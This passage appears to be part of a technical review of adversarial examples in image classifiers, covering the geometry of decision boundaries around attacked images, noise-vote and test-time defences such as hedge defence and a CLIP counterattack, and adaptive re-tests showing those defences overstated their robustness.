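which requires p to be above 13%, or more than one input in eight. This counts every mistake as equally harmful. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, the defence is worthwhile only if a successful attack does about 150 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That may be true of a stop sign, but misreading 13% of untouched signs is also dangerous.

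A stricter detector wrongly flags fewer clean inputs but misses more attacks. When the detector used a black-box re-attack instead of BIM, it recognised 96.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, which reduces false alarms to 36 per real attack. But it caught only 77.5% of adversarial examples, and only 52.4% of those made with FGSM. After correction with DeepFool, the system labelled 74.5% of adversarial examples correctly. At these rates, attacks would still have to make up about 4.6% of inputs before the defence reduced errors overall.

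Reducing false alarms to one per real attack would require a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the step counts of clean images follow a bell curve, the threshold would have to be 3.09 standard deviations below the mean instead of 1.28. In the earlier example, where clean images took 60 iterations on average with a standard deviation of 20, the threshold would fall from 34.4 to −1.8. No image can take fewer than zero iterations, so the detector would never flag anything. Real step counts may not follow a bell curve, but a detector still can't reach that rate if more than one clean image in 1,000 changes label as quickly as the adversarial images it should catch.

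## The shape of the boundary around an adversarial example

A re-attack that follows the gradient can lead back to the original class whether the boundary is flat or curved, so its high return rates are weak evidence about the boundary's shape. Random noise gives better evidence because it has no preferred direction, so how often it restores the original label depends on how much of the space around the adversarial example belongs to the original class.

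### Noise behind a flat boundary

Suppose an adversarial example lies at depth t behind a flat boundary, and someone adds noise of ℓ2 length r in a random direction. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. In d dimensions, this part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about r/√d. The image returns to its original class if the perpendicular part points towards the boundary and is longer than t, which happens with probability

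P(return) ≈ Φ(−t√d / r),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so noise of length 0.1 typically moves an image only 0.0018 towards or away from the boundary. The factor √d weakens noise as a way to correct adversarial examples, just as it weakens noise against clean images. At a depth of 0.0003, the average for Carlini–Wagner examples in the main experiment of Morimoto and colleagues, the noise moves the image back across the boundary 43% of the time. This falls to 5% at a depth of 0.003 and almost zero at 0.02. Longer noise brings the probability closer to one half but never above it, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

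A majority vote among many noisy copies doesn't help when the boundary is flat. If each copy has a 43% chance of returning to the correct label, the majority of 25 copies is correct only about 25% of the time, and adding more copies lowers that chance further.

### How a bulge changes the odds

Now suppose that the wrong-class region bulges towards the original input, and that the attack stopped just inside the tip of the bulge. Moving sideways from there can also lead out of the region, because the boundary curves back on all sides. Over a sideways distance s, a surface with curvature b falls back by bs²/2. In high dimensions almost all of the noise is sideways, so s is close to r. Let b be the average curvature over all directions along the boundary, positive when the wrong-class region bulges towards the original input. The perpendicular part of the noise then has to cover only t − br²/2,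 and the probability becomes

P(return) ≈ Φ(√d · (br/2 − t/r)).

The probability that noise restores the original label exceeds one half when br²/2 is greater than t. If b is negative, the original class's region bulges into the wrong class's region, and noise restores the label less often than it would with a flat boundary. The approximation works best when many directions contribute to the average. If a few sharply curved directions dominate, the result varies more between noise samples.

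Even a slightly curved boundary can let random noise restore the correct label more often than not. Suppose the wrong-class region is a ball of radius 10 in the space of CIFAR-10 images, so that b = 0.1, and the adversarial example lies on its surface. Noise of length 0.1 then restores the label 61% of the time, and a vote among 25 noisy copies restores it 87% of the time. The ball's radius is a hundred times the length of the noise, so a two-dimensional slice through the boundary would look flat at the scale of the noise.

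### Votes among noisy copies

Morimoto and colleagues tested such a vote against their re-attack. They adapted it from a text defence that replaces words with synonyms and takes a vote over the labels of the altered sentences. For each adversarial example, they made 25 copies with noise of a fixed length and took the majority label. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the predictions of the flat-boundary formula, which use each attack's average depth as measured by the DeepFool re-attack.

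| First attack | Average depth | Copies returning if flat, noise 0.1 | Votes succeeding if flat, noise 0.1 | Votes that succeeded, noise 0.1 | Votes that succeeded, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0003 | 43% | 25% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| BIM | 0.0005 | 39% | 13% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0006 | 37% | 9% | 71.8% | 68.3% |
| FGSM | 0.0032 | 4% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.0% |
| LocalSearch | 0.0194 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 17.0% |

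For the three shallowest attacks, the vote succeeded far more often than a flat boundary allows. The gap is even wider on ImageNet, where BIM examples had an average depth of 0.0008. At that depth and a noise length of 0.1, a flat boundary would let only about one noisy copy in a thousand return, but the vote restored 97.4% of the examples. A few deep examples may have raised the average, but even at zero depth a flat boundary can't produce more than about 50%.

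Morimoto and colleagues had expected that figure at most and call the results counterintuitive. They infer that the adversarial example lies in a convex region that protrudes towards the original class.

The HopSkipJump results also support this inference. The attack's binary search leaves many images so close to the boundary that depth hardly matters, which isolates the effect of curvature. Any smooth boundary looks flat on a small enough scale, and the curvature term in the formula, br/2, grows with the length of the noise. The vote should therefore succeed about half the time with very short noise and more often with longer noise. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 52.5% of the time at a length of 0.001, 55.2% at 0.01 and 71.8% at 0.1. On MNIST the rates were 55.1%, 96.3% and 99.6%.

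The vote makes the bulge look larger than it is because it turns a small advantage per copy into a large majority. If every Carlini–Wagner example on CIFAR-10 had the same chance of returning, a 58% chance per copy would be enough to produce the measured 79%. By the formula, this requires an average curvature of 0.13, or a radius of about 7.5. That radius is almost fifty times the length of the average attack, so the curve is gentle and "protrusion" overstates it.

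The same curvature would make nearly every vote succeed at a noise length of 1, but only 82% did. Either the boundary straightens out farther away, or the examples differ, and the boundary bulges at about four in five of them and is flat or curves inward at the rest. The published averages fit both explanations.

Too much noise also obscures the image. Noise of length 10 changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 46 grey levels, and the vote then restored only 15% of Carlini–Wagner examples. On ImageNet, the same length changes each value by fewer than seven grey levels, and the vote restored 92%. The noise length therefore has to be tuned for each kind of data, whereas the gradient re-attack adjusts its length automatically.

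### Region-based classification and OptMargin

Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Zhenqiang Gong proposed a similar vote as a defence for images in 2017. Their region-based classification draws samples from a small cube centred on the input and returns the most common label. They chose the largest cube that didn't lower accuracy on clean images. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) tested this method on 100 images from each dataset, with 100 samples per image. The table shows the share of images that ordinary networks labelled correctly.

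| Images | MNIST, input alone | MNIST, region vote | CIFAR-10, input alone | CIFAR-10, region vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| FGSM, fixed budget | 9% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

The CIFAR-10 cube allowed each value to change by up to 0.02, so the noise had a typical length of 0.64. That is between the 0.1 and 1 that Morimoto and colleagues used, and the 71% is not far from their 79% and 82%, although the networks were different. On a small set of ImageNet images, the vote correctly labelled 64% of Carlini–Wagner examples, almost the same as its 66% on clean images.

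Warren He and colleagues designed OptMargin to defeat this vote. It extends the Carlini–Wagner attack by requiring the classifier to mislabel 20 images at once: the adversarial example itself and 19 copies, each shifted by a fixed random vector. The vectors have equal length and are orthogonal to one another. The attack minimises the sum of the 20 losses together with the size of the perturbation. If the classifier gives the wrong label in 19 random directions around the image, it probably does so in most others too.

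The flat-boundary formula predicts quite well how much larger the perturbation must be for this extra security on CIFAR-10. The shifts had a length of 1.74, so their perpendicular parts had a standard deviation of about 0.031. The largest of 19 such values is typically 1.84 standard deviations, so the attack has to go about 0.058 past the boundary. Converted to ℓ2 lengths, the average perturbation grew from 0.179 for Carlini–Wagner to 0.246 for OptMargin, an increase of 0.067. A bulge would have required an even larger perturbation, but the attack can search for a broader part of the wrong region.

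On MNIST the perturbation grew by 2.4, over four times what a flat boundary would require. He and colleagues write that the change was visible, although the original digit was still clear.

### Looking outwards from the adversarial example

He and colleagues also measured the distance from each image to the boundary in many random directions. They moved along 1,000 orthogonal directions on CIFAR-10, and both ways along 784 on MNIST, until the label changed. From a typical Carlini–Wagner example, a small step in nearly every direction led to the original class. If the boundary were flat, only half of the directions would lead there, so this is more direct evidence of a bulge than the vote.

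The MNIST measurements are flawed, however, because He and colleagues clipped the perturbed images to the valid pixel range, which changed the directions of the perturbations (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*). In a sample of 100 digits, no two of the clipped directions were still orthogonal. A black pixel can only become brighter, so after clipping, a step and its opposite each brighten part of the background and no longer point in opposite directions. The problem should be smaller on CIFAR-10, where fewer pixels are completely black or white.

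OptMargin examples were farther from the decision boundary than Carlini–Wagner examples, but closer to it than clean images. To test whether this difference could be used to detect them, He and colleagues trained a small network on the sorted distances and on how many directions led to the same few classes. On ordinary MNIST networks, it wrongly flagged 9.6% of clean images and missed 7.2% of OptMargin examples. A version trained only on Carlini–Wagner examples missed 74.1% of the OptMargin ones. On ImageNet, FGSM examples were too far from the boundary for the method, and it made errors on about 40% of both clean and attacked images. Collecting the distances took up to 70 seconds per image, and they leave open whether an attacker could imitate the boundary around a clean image more closely.

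### Fifty directions at once

Paiton and colleagues started from the clean image instead. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction orthogonal to the first, and so on until they had 50 orthogonal directions. They also sampled 100 random directions within each of the resulting subspaces. The table shows how many images two networks still classified correctly when the perturbation was restricted to one of these directions.

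| ℓ2 size allowed | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

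For the ordinary network, the boundary in the tenth direction was still within 0.25 of most images. Even in the fiftieth direction, the perturbations were hardly noticeable. The distance usually grew smoothly between these directions, though in a few cases the boundary was much farther away. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary stays close to natural images throughout large subspaces. They reject Szegedy's suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated. They also reject the idea, which they attribute to Yu and colleagues, that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples.

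The sampled distances probably make the boundary look somewhat closer than it is. Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points within the valid pixel range, which for the ordinary network left as few as 40% of the sampled directions. Distant boundary points are more likely to fall outside that range, so the sample over-represents short distances. The problem was worse on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits.

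The boundary also can't be flat on this scale, because it remains close to the input in fifty directions. If it were a single flat sheet, the shortest path would meet it at a right angle, and every direction orthogonal to that path would run parallel to the sheet and never reach it. A CIFAR-10 image has nine other classes, so flat sheets could account for at most nine directions. The search is only approximate, which may explain some of the others, but the boundary must still bend around the input in some of the fifty.

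### Whether the findings conflict

Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature, using 50 images and ten boundary points per image. They chose networks with smooth activation functions because a ReLU network consists of flat pieces with no curvature to measure. Near natural images, the boundaries of ordinary networks tended to have negative average curvature. According to the paper, positive curvature means that the boundary bows inward towards the input, and negative curvature means that it bows outward. At first sight, this result contradicts the bulge that Morimoto and colleagues infer, because it seems to mean that the wrong-class region recedes from the input.

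The derivation by Paiton and colleagues implies the opposite. They define F as the logit of the correct class minus that of the wrong one, and the curvature as minus the second derivative of F along the boundary, divided by the length of F's gradient. Negative curvature therefore means that F rises when one moves sideways from the boundary point in either direction. Since a higher F favours the correct class, the region of the wrong class must narrow to a tip that bulges towards the input.

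A remark elsewhere in the paper confirms that positive curvature means the boundary wraps around the input. According to this remark, the boundary point nearest to a clean image can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the boundary. If the boundary wrapped around the input more tightly than that, some other boundary point would be closer. The restriction would be unnecessary if positive curvature meant that the wrong class bulged toward the input, because the tip of the bulge would be the nearest point however sharp it was.

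Paiton and colleagues take their sign convention from *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017). There, positive curvature means that the boundary lies inside a disc, so a smaller sideways perturbation reaches it. "Bowing outward" therefore describes the edges of the boundary, which curve away from the input while the middle comes closest to it. The negative average curvature that Paiton and colleagues report corresponds to a positive b in the noise formula. The two papers agree on the direction of the curve.

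To compute curvature, Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary as a graph over local coordinates. The sign of their final formula flips if the last axis points the other way, and they don't state how they oriented that axis, so the agreement is likely but not certain.

Earlier measurements point to the same shape. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) reports the average curvature at boundary points near clean images and near DeepFool examples. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the curvature had one sign at 97% and 94% of the points near clean images, and the opposite sign at 96% and 93% of those near adversarial examples. The paper's text and results table give opposite signs for each group. The paper also defines F both as the current class's score minus its rival's and as the reverse. When each set of signs is paired with the matching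 definition of F, both describe a wrong-class region that bulges towards the clean image.

Fawzi and colleagues used this asymmetry to correct labels. Their algorithm compares the current class with every rival, averages the second derivative over random directions, and flags the image if the result is above a threshold. It then returns the rival with the highest value, the class that gains the most from a random sideways step. On ImageNet, it recovered the correct label for 92% of DeepFool examples for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. Detection became less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times as large, because the method depends on the shape of the nearby boundary.

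Their curvature figures deserve some caution. Paiton and colleagues note that the formula in related work by the same group projects onto the boundary without first scaling the gradient to length one, so it doesn't remove the perpendicular direction properly. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* prints the same formula. But the noise votes lead to the same conclusion without using second derivatives.

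The remaining disagreement is about how sharp the bulge is and in which directions. Paiton and colleagues argue against a spike, and the radius of 7.5 estimated above is much too large for one. Their fifty directions are also less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions and were chosen because the boundary is close there, whereas noise gives equal weight to every dimension. Like a saddle, a boundary can bend around the input in a few directions and curve gently away from it in thousands of others.

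Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the second derivatives at boundary points near 100 CIFAR-10 images to find a small subspace in which the boundary bends strongly around the input. The boundary was almost flat in ordinary random directions. Adding random vectors from this subspace to new images fooled a small network on nearly 85% of them. These vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most of the images.

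The theorem Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016 can't settle the question, because its curvature term measures only how sharply the boundary bends at its tightest point and doesn't show which way it bends.

A better test would move each adversarial example back along its path until it lies exactly on the boundary, which removes the effect of depth, and then add noise in opposite pairs, v and −v. If the boundary is flat, exactly one member of each pair returns to the original class. If it bulges, pairs in which both members return are more common than pairs in which neither does, and if it curves the other way, the reverse is true. Repeating this at several noise lengths would give b for each image. Computing the curvature at the same points would test the sign convention and show whether a fifth of the examples really lack a bulge.

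### Pockets, filaments and broad regions

In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues examined whether the region of each label is connected or broken into isolated pockets. They looked for paths between images with the same predicted label. If the straight line between two images left the region, their algorithm moved the midpoint back into it and repeated this on both halves. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, one of which paired an ordinary photograph with an adversarial example that CaffeNet assigned to the same class. For this network, at least, an image perturbed so that it is labeled "puma" is therefore in the same connected region as photographs of real pumas.

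Two large regions can be joined by a thin filament, so a connected region isn't necessarily broad. Adding noise can distinguish these cases. If the wrong-class region were a filament much thinner than the noise, almost every noisy copy would leave it. With noise of length 0.1 on CIFAR-10, more than a fifth of the votes on Carlini–Wagner examples failed, so many of these examples must lie in wider regions. The results fit a broad region with a gently curved boundary better than either a pocket or a filament.

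In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) fix the total volume of wrongly labelled images within the attacker's budget and ask which arrangement is worst for each defence. For noise, they find that the worst case is a single large ball around the attacked image, because most noisy copies stay inside it, and the best case is a thin filament. For a filter that pulls images back towards natural ones, the worst case is a thin cylinder that reaches almost to the clean image. Because the two defences fail on different shapes, combining them should work better than using either alone.

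The size of the whole boundary may matter too. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates it by drawing random points, attacking each with FGSM at a very small budget, and counting how many change label. The points that change label lie in a thin tube around the boundary, and the tube's volume is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface area. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, a smaller boundary was associated with higher accuracy. The relation was less stable for fully connected networks.

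Burfitt and colleagues suggest that tubes of several widths could also reveal curvature, but leave this to future work. They would have to count the two sides of the boundary separately to find the sign of the curvature. Around a ball, for example, the outer half of the tube is larger than the inner half, but adding the halves cancels the difference to a first approximation.

### What adversarial training changes

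The table of distances shows that adversarial training moves the boundary away from natural images. Paiton and colleagues report that it also flattens the boundary, more so near the images than far from them. Training method mattered much more than architecture in their comparison of a ResNet-50 with a larger network. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 also had a greater variety of wrong classes near most kinds of image. This could make correction harder, since a second perturbation has more ways to enter a third class.

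Tests by He and colleagues don't show the weaker noise vote that a flatter boundary should produce. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, region-based classification correctly labelled 79% of Carlini–Wagner examples, compared with 71% on the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images was lower than the ordinary network's, at 86%, so the vote reversed nearly all the attack's effect. A vote among 100 samples succeeds 90% of the time if each sample has only a 57% chance of being labelled correctly. With noise of length 0.64, the formula gives this chance at a radius of curvature of about 100, more than a hundred times the length of the perturbation, so a boundary can become much flatter and still favour the vote.

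Adversarial training didn't protect the network from OptMargin, which left only 5% of images correctly labelled under the vote. The average OptMargin perturbation on this network was only 7% larger than the Carlini–Wagner one. He et al. also found that adversarial training had no consistent effect on the distance from clean images to the boundary in random directions, which increased on CIFAR-10 but decreased on MNIST.

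Stalder and colleagues apply noise both during training and at test time, so the network can adapt its decision boundary to the noise. They add Gaussian noise to each image, then smooth it with a bilateral filter, which blurs small variations while preserving edges. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network without either step classified 0.2% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of about 8/255. The filter alone raised this to 1.0%, noise alone to 25.5%, and both together to 36.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74.5% to 67.9%.

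An attacker who expects noise can average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input and aim for a point where most of them get the wrong label, much as OptMargin does. Against this attack, the combined defence's accuracy fell from 36.5% to 18.9%. Adding the same two steps to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.3% to 67.2%, and its accuracy was still 62.4% when the attack averaged over the noise.

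## Second perturbations applied without knowing whether the input was attacked

Stalder and colleagues add noise and a filter to every image, so they need no detector. The gradient re-attack needs one because it would otherwise give every correctly labelled clean image a wrong label. Even with a detector, it caused 13% of clean CIFAR-10 images to be mislabelled.

A defense can apply a second perturbation to every input only if the perturbation leaves most correct labels unchanged. Four methods from 2021 to 2025 try to meet this condition by limiting how far or how often they change the image and by choosing an objective that doesn't require a new label. Each takes a few gradient steps from the image x that the classifier receives, then accepts the label of the resulting image. The methods differ mainly in their loss.

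### Raising confidence in the current label

The simplest of these objectives is the reverse of a re-attack. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, put a step in front of the classifier that makes its current label ŷ more certain. Starting from γ = 0, this "anti-adversary layer" twice applies the update

γ ← γ − 0.15 · sign(gradient of the cross-entropy for ŷ at x + γ).

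The layer moves a correctly labelled image away from the boundary without changing its label, so clean accuracy hardly changes. But it also preserves wrong labels. In the linear example, DeepFool's result at (0.552, 0.736) had f = −0.4 and a depth of 0.08. The layer lowers both inputs by 0.3, which reduces f to −2.5 and increases the depth to 0.5.

The layer therefore can't correct an adversarial example that already fools the network without it, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge. Its purpose is to make such examples harder to find. An attacker who probes the defended model sees scores for an image that the layer has already moved away from the boundary, and so learns little about where the boundary is. When Alfarra and colleagues added the layer to an otherwise undefended CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a black-box attack with 10,000 queries rose from 4.8% to 72.7%, and clean accuracy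 stayed at 93.7%.

### Raising the loss of every class

"Hedge defence", which Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, introduced, attacks all C classes at once. It maximises the sum of their cross-entropies,

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_C),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the softmax probabilities. The defence adds random noise of up to 8/255 per value, takes 20 signed gradient steps of 4/255, and after each step clips the total change to 8/255.

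Wu and colleagues expect a step that attacks every class to hurt the wrong classes more than the right one, because adversarial training flattens the loss for the right class. Their measurements on one adversarially trained network support this. The wrong class generally had the steeper loss in images that hedge defence corrected, and the right class generally had the steeper loss in images where the defence made a correct prediction wrong.

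The gradient of the sum shows how much depends on this condition. It equals

the sum over all classes c of (C · p_c − 1) · ∇z_c.

For two classes, the gradient reduces to (2p₁ − 1) · ∇(z₁ − z₂), so each small step increases the lead of whichever class is ahead, as the anti-adversary layer does. Only the random start or a step that overshoots can change the label. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a two-class linear model in which it moves attacked inputs back, but they use the raw scores instead of the cross-entropy. With the cross-entropy, the steps in that model would go in the opposite direction.

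Correction is more feasible when there are more classes. Suppose there are ten, with a probability of 0.5 for the wrong class, 0.4 for the original and 0.0125 for each of the others. The weights are then 4, 3 and −0.875. The step raises both leading logits, and the original class overtakes the wrong one only if its logit rises faster despite its smaller weight.

Wu and colleagues also tested hedge defence on a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. The table compares the defence with random noise of the same maximum size. Square and RayS are black-box attacks that tend to stop at their first success. The Carlini–Wagner attack here uses the original method's logit difference within a fixed budget.

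| Attack | Accuracy without defence | With random noise | With hedge defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| FAB | 0.0% | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| RayS | 0.0% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.8% | 74.6% | 74.7% |
| Square | 0.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, fixed budget | 0.0% | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Noise alone corrected most of the images successfully attacked by the two minimum-norm attacks, FAB and DeepFool, but neither defence corrected any images attacked with PGD. Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of FAB, DeepFool, Square and RayS to stopping too close to the decision boundary.

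The noise has an ℓ2 length of about 1. If the boundary were flat, it would correct at most half of the examples, so the figures for FAB, RayS and DeepFool also support the idea that the boundary bulges gently, as the noise votes suggested. Hedge defence did no better than noise on this network, so its 20 gradient steps added nothing without adversarial training.

### Restoring agreement between altered copies

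An attack on the label also disturbs properties of an image that have nothing to do with labels. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, use one that a defender can check without knowing the class. They crop and recolour the image to make four copies, which a network should still represent in similar ways. A small extra network, trained only on clean images, turns the classifier's features for each copy into a vector z. For copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

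−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/0.2) / the sum over k of exp(cos(zᵢ, z_k)/0.2) ],

where the sum also includes copies of other images. The loss is "self-supervised", meaning that the image itself supplies the right answer.

Suppose two copies of an image have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with each of ten copies of other images, which gives a loss of 0.17. If an attack lowers the first similarity to 0.6 and raises the others to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.17. The defence starts with random noise and takes 40 steps to lower this loss, keeping the change within twice the attacker's budget.

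Mao and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 34.4% on a network without adversarial training. Their method doesn't retrace the attack, although they call it a reversal. Among images that returned to the right class, the features ended on average only about 10% closer to those of the clean image. The defence also changes clean images, and accuracy on them often drops as the permitted change grows.

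### Pushing CLIP's embedding away from where it started

CLIP is an image–text model that learned from 400 million captioned images. One encoder turns an image into a vector, its embedding, and another does the same for text. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity. This works even for classes it wasn't trained to recognise, but adversarial training tends to damage that ability. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that three kinds of adversarial fine-tuning lowered average clean accuracy over 16 datasets from 61.5% to between 40% and 51%.

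Xing and colleagues leave the model alone and change the image. If f is the image encoder, their "test-time counterattack" maximises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖,

with no value changing by more than 4/255. It starts from random noise, since the distance is zero at x itself, and follows the gradient for two steps. The final perturbation is a weighted average in which the noise counts for 1.6%, the first step for 11.7% and the second for 86.7%.

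The loss contains no classes, so nothing in it guarantees that the embedding moves towards the right caption. For a clean image, any large move is more likely to do harm. The method therefore first measures how much the random noise moves the embedding:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

If τ is 0.2 or more, the method keeps the noise and takes no further steps. This threshold serves as a built-in attack detector. Raising it to 0.4 increased average accuracy under attack from 39.2% to 44.5% but cut clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%.

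### Accuracy in the original tests

Three of the four groups tested the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, AWP, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The CLIP figures are averages over 16 datasets under PGD.

| Method | Model and budget | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | AWP, 8/255 | 88.3%, 88.3% | 60.5%, 79.2% |
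| Hedge defence | AWP, 8/255 | 88.3%, 87.0% | 60.5%, 66.7% |
| Self-supervised reversal | AWP, 8/255 | shown only as a graph for other networks | 60.6%, 67.2% |
| CLIP counterattack | CLIP, 1/255 | 61.5%, 59.8% | 2.7%, 39.2% |
| CLIP counterattack, five steps | CLIP, 4/255 | 61.5%, 56.0% | 0.1%, 20.6% |

Clean accuracy with CLIP fell much more on some datasets than on average. On ImageNet, the two-step counterattack lowered it from 59.7% to 49.4%, and the five-step version to 34.0%. Xing and colleagues also tried the older methods on CLIP at a budget of 1/255. Accuracy under attack was 13.8% with hedge defence and 12.0% with the anti-adversary layer. The layer also lowered clean accuracy by four points, so its steps must sometimes have been large enough to change a label despite the theory.

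Small losses on clean images matter when attacks are rare. On AWP, hedge defence loses 1.3 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 6.2 under attack, so it reduces total errors only if more than 17% of inputs are adversarial. The threshold is 13% for the re-attack behind a detector and 4.6% for the CLIP counterattack at 1/255.

### Stability under noise and what it says about depth

The threshold on τ stops the counterattack when noise moves the embedding a lot. The closeness argument would suggest the opposite, since an image near the decision boundary should be easy to push back across it. Xing and colleagues computed τ for 100 images from each dataset, before and after a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. The embeddings of attacked images moved unusually little under small noise, and disproportionately far only under stronger noise. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" and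 describe the attacked image as trapped in toxic surroundings.

They contrast their finding with Wu and colleagues' report that adversarial examples are vulnerable to small noise, but the two results are compatible. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the examples that noise corrected came mostly from attacks that stop near the boundary, and noise corrected none of the PGD examples on an undefended network. In the CLIP tests, noise alone raised average accuracy under PGD only from 2.7% to 3.9%.

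τ measures how quickly an image's embedding changes, not how far the image is from the boundary. An image with a very stable embedding can still lie close to the boundary between two captions. Because the captions' embeddings are fixed, τ does limit how quickly the class scores can change. By the earlier formula, depth is roughly the wrong class's margin divided by the size of its gradient. A fixed-budget attack raises the margin, and false stability suggests that it may also shrink the gradient. Both effects would put the image deeper in the wrong class, so the argument that minimum-norm adversarial examples lie close to the boundary can't be extended to PGD.

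The theory that Xing and colleagues offer for false stability is less convincing than the measurement. They argue that the attack follows the directions to which the encoder responds most, and that random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. But noise has an equally tiny component in any given direction at a clean image. For small noise of up to ε per value, the average squared movement of the embedding is

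(ε²/3) · the sum of the squares of all entries of J,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. False stability requires this sum to be smaller at the attacked image, and their argument doesn't show that it is.

Later measurements also show that the effect is not universal. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, measured the response to noise on 20 datasets as attacks grew stronger. It rose, fell or levelled off depending on the dataset. On a set of sketches, it rose between attack budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 and fell again at 8/255.

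Kim and Um then replaced the noise with mild everyday changes such as a small rotation, shift or blur. The embeddings of attacked images moved more than those of clean images, and the movement grew steadily with the strength of the attack on every dataset. An attacked image can therefore be stable under faint noise but unstable under a slight shift, so "trapped" describes its response to the noise but not to other small changes. The term doesn't describe its response to the gradient either, since two gradient steps recovered many labels.

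### Re-tests that take the defence into account

Most of these results come from attacks on the undefended classifier, with the defence added afterwards. Wu and colleagues left hedge defence out while generating adversarial examples because including it made the attacks much weaker, and they report that the defence still worked against several attacks designed to counter it. Xing and colleagues assume the attacker has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the counterattack.

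Mao and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to fool the classifier while keeping the self-supervised loss low. On one network, accuracy under the ordinary attack was 52.4% without the defence and 54.6% with it. When the attacker weighted the second goal heavily enough to cancel the defence's benefit, accuracy rose to 60.8% with or without the defence. They concluded that the attacker does best to ignore the defence, because pursuing both goals makes the attack less effective at fooling the classifier.

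That conclusion didn't survive a stronger test. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine defences that run an optimisation or similar computation on each input. All nine had overstated their robustness. Three of them are methods described above, each tested on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255:

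| Defence | Classifier alone | With defence, as first reported | With defence, re-tested | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge defence | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.0% | 46 times as long |
| Self-supervised reversal | 59.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% | 407 times as long |
| Anti-adversary layer | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8 times as long |

The anti-adversary layer made no difference to an attack that uses only labels. Croce and colleagues explain that the layer has the same decision boundary as the classifier behind it, so it can only obscure the scores. The losses for the other two methods are small. Two percentage points on 1,000 images is 20 images, and hedge defence matched the classifier alone on two other networks. Croce and colleagues had no official code for hedge defence and wrote their own version. They also ran the self-supervised reversal on smaller batches, which may have hurt it. It is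 safer to conclude that neither method added robustness than that both reduced it.

Closeness to the boundary helps explain the original gains. AutoAttack doesn't make an error more confident once it has found one, so its successful examples can be close to the boundary and easy to undo. When it fails, it returns the clean image by default. If the classifier is already robust, a test that feeds AutoAttack's output to a defended model therefore consists largely of clean images. On AWP, the self-supervised reversal added 6.6 points under AutoAttack but only 0.5 under PGD.

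The omitted images are the ones this kind of defence is most likely to harm. A failed attack often leaves the image correctly classified but just short of the boundary, and a defence that perturbs every input can then push it across. The closeness to the boundary that makes a successful attack easier to correct also makes these images easier to misclassify.

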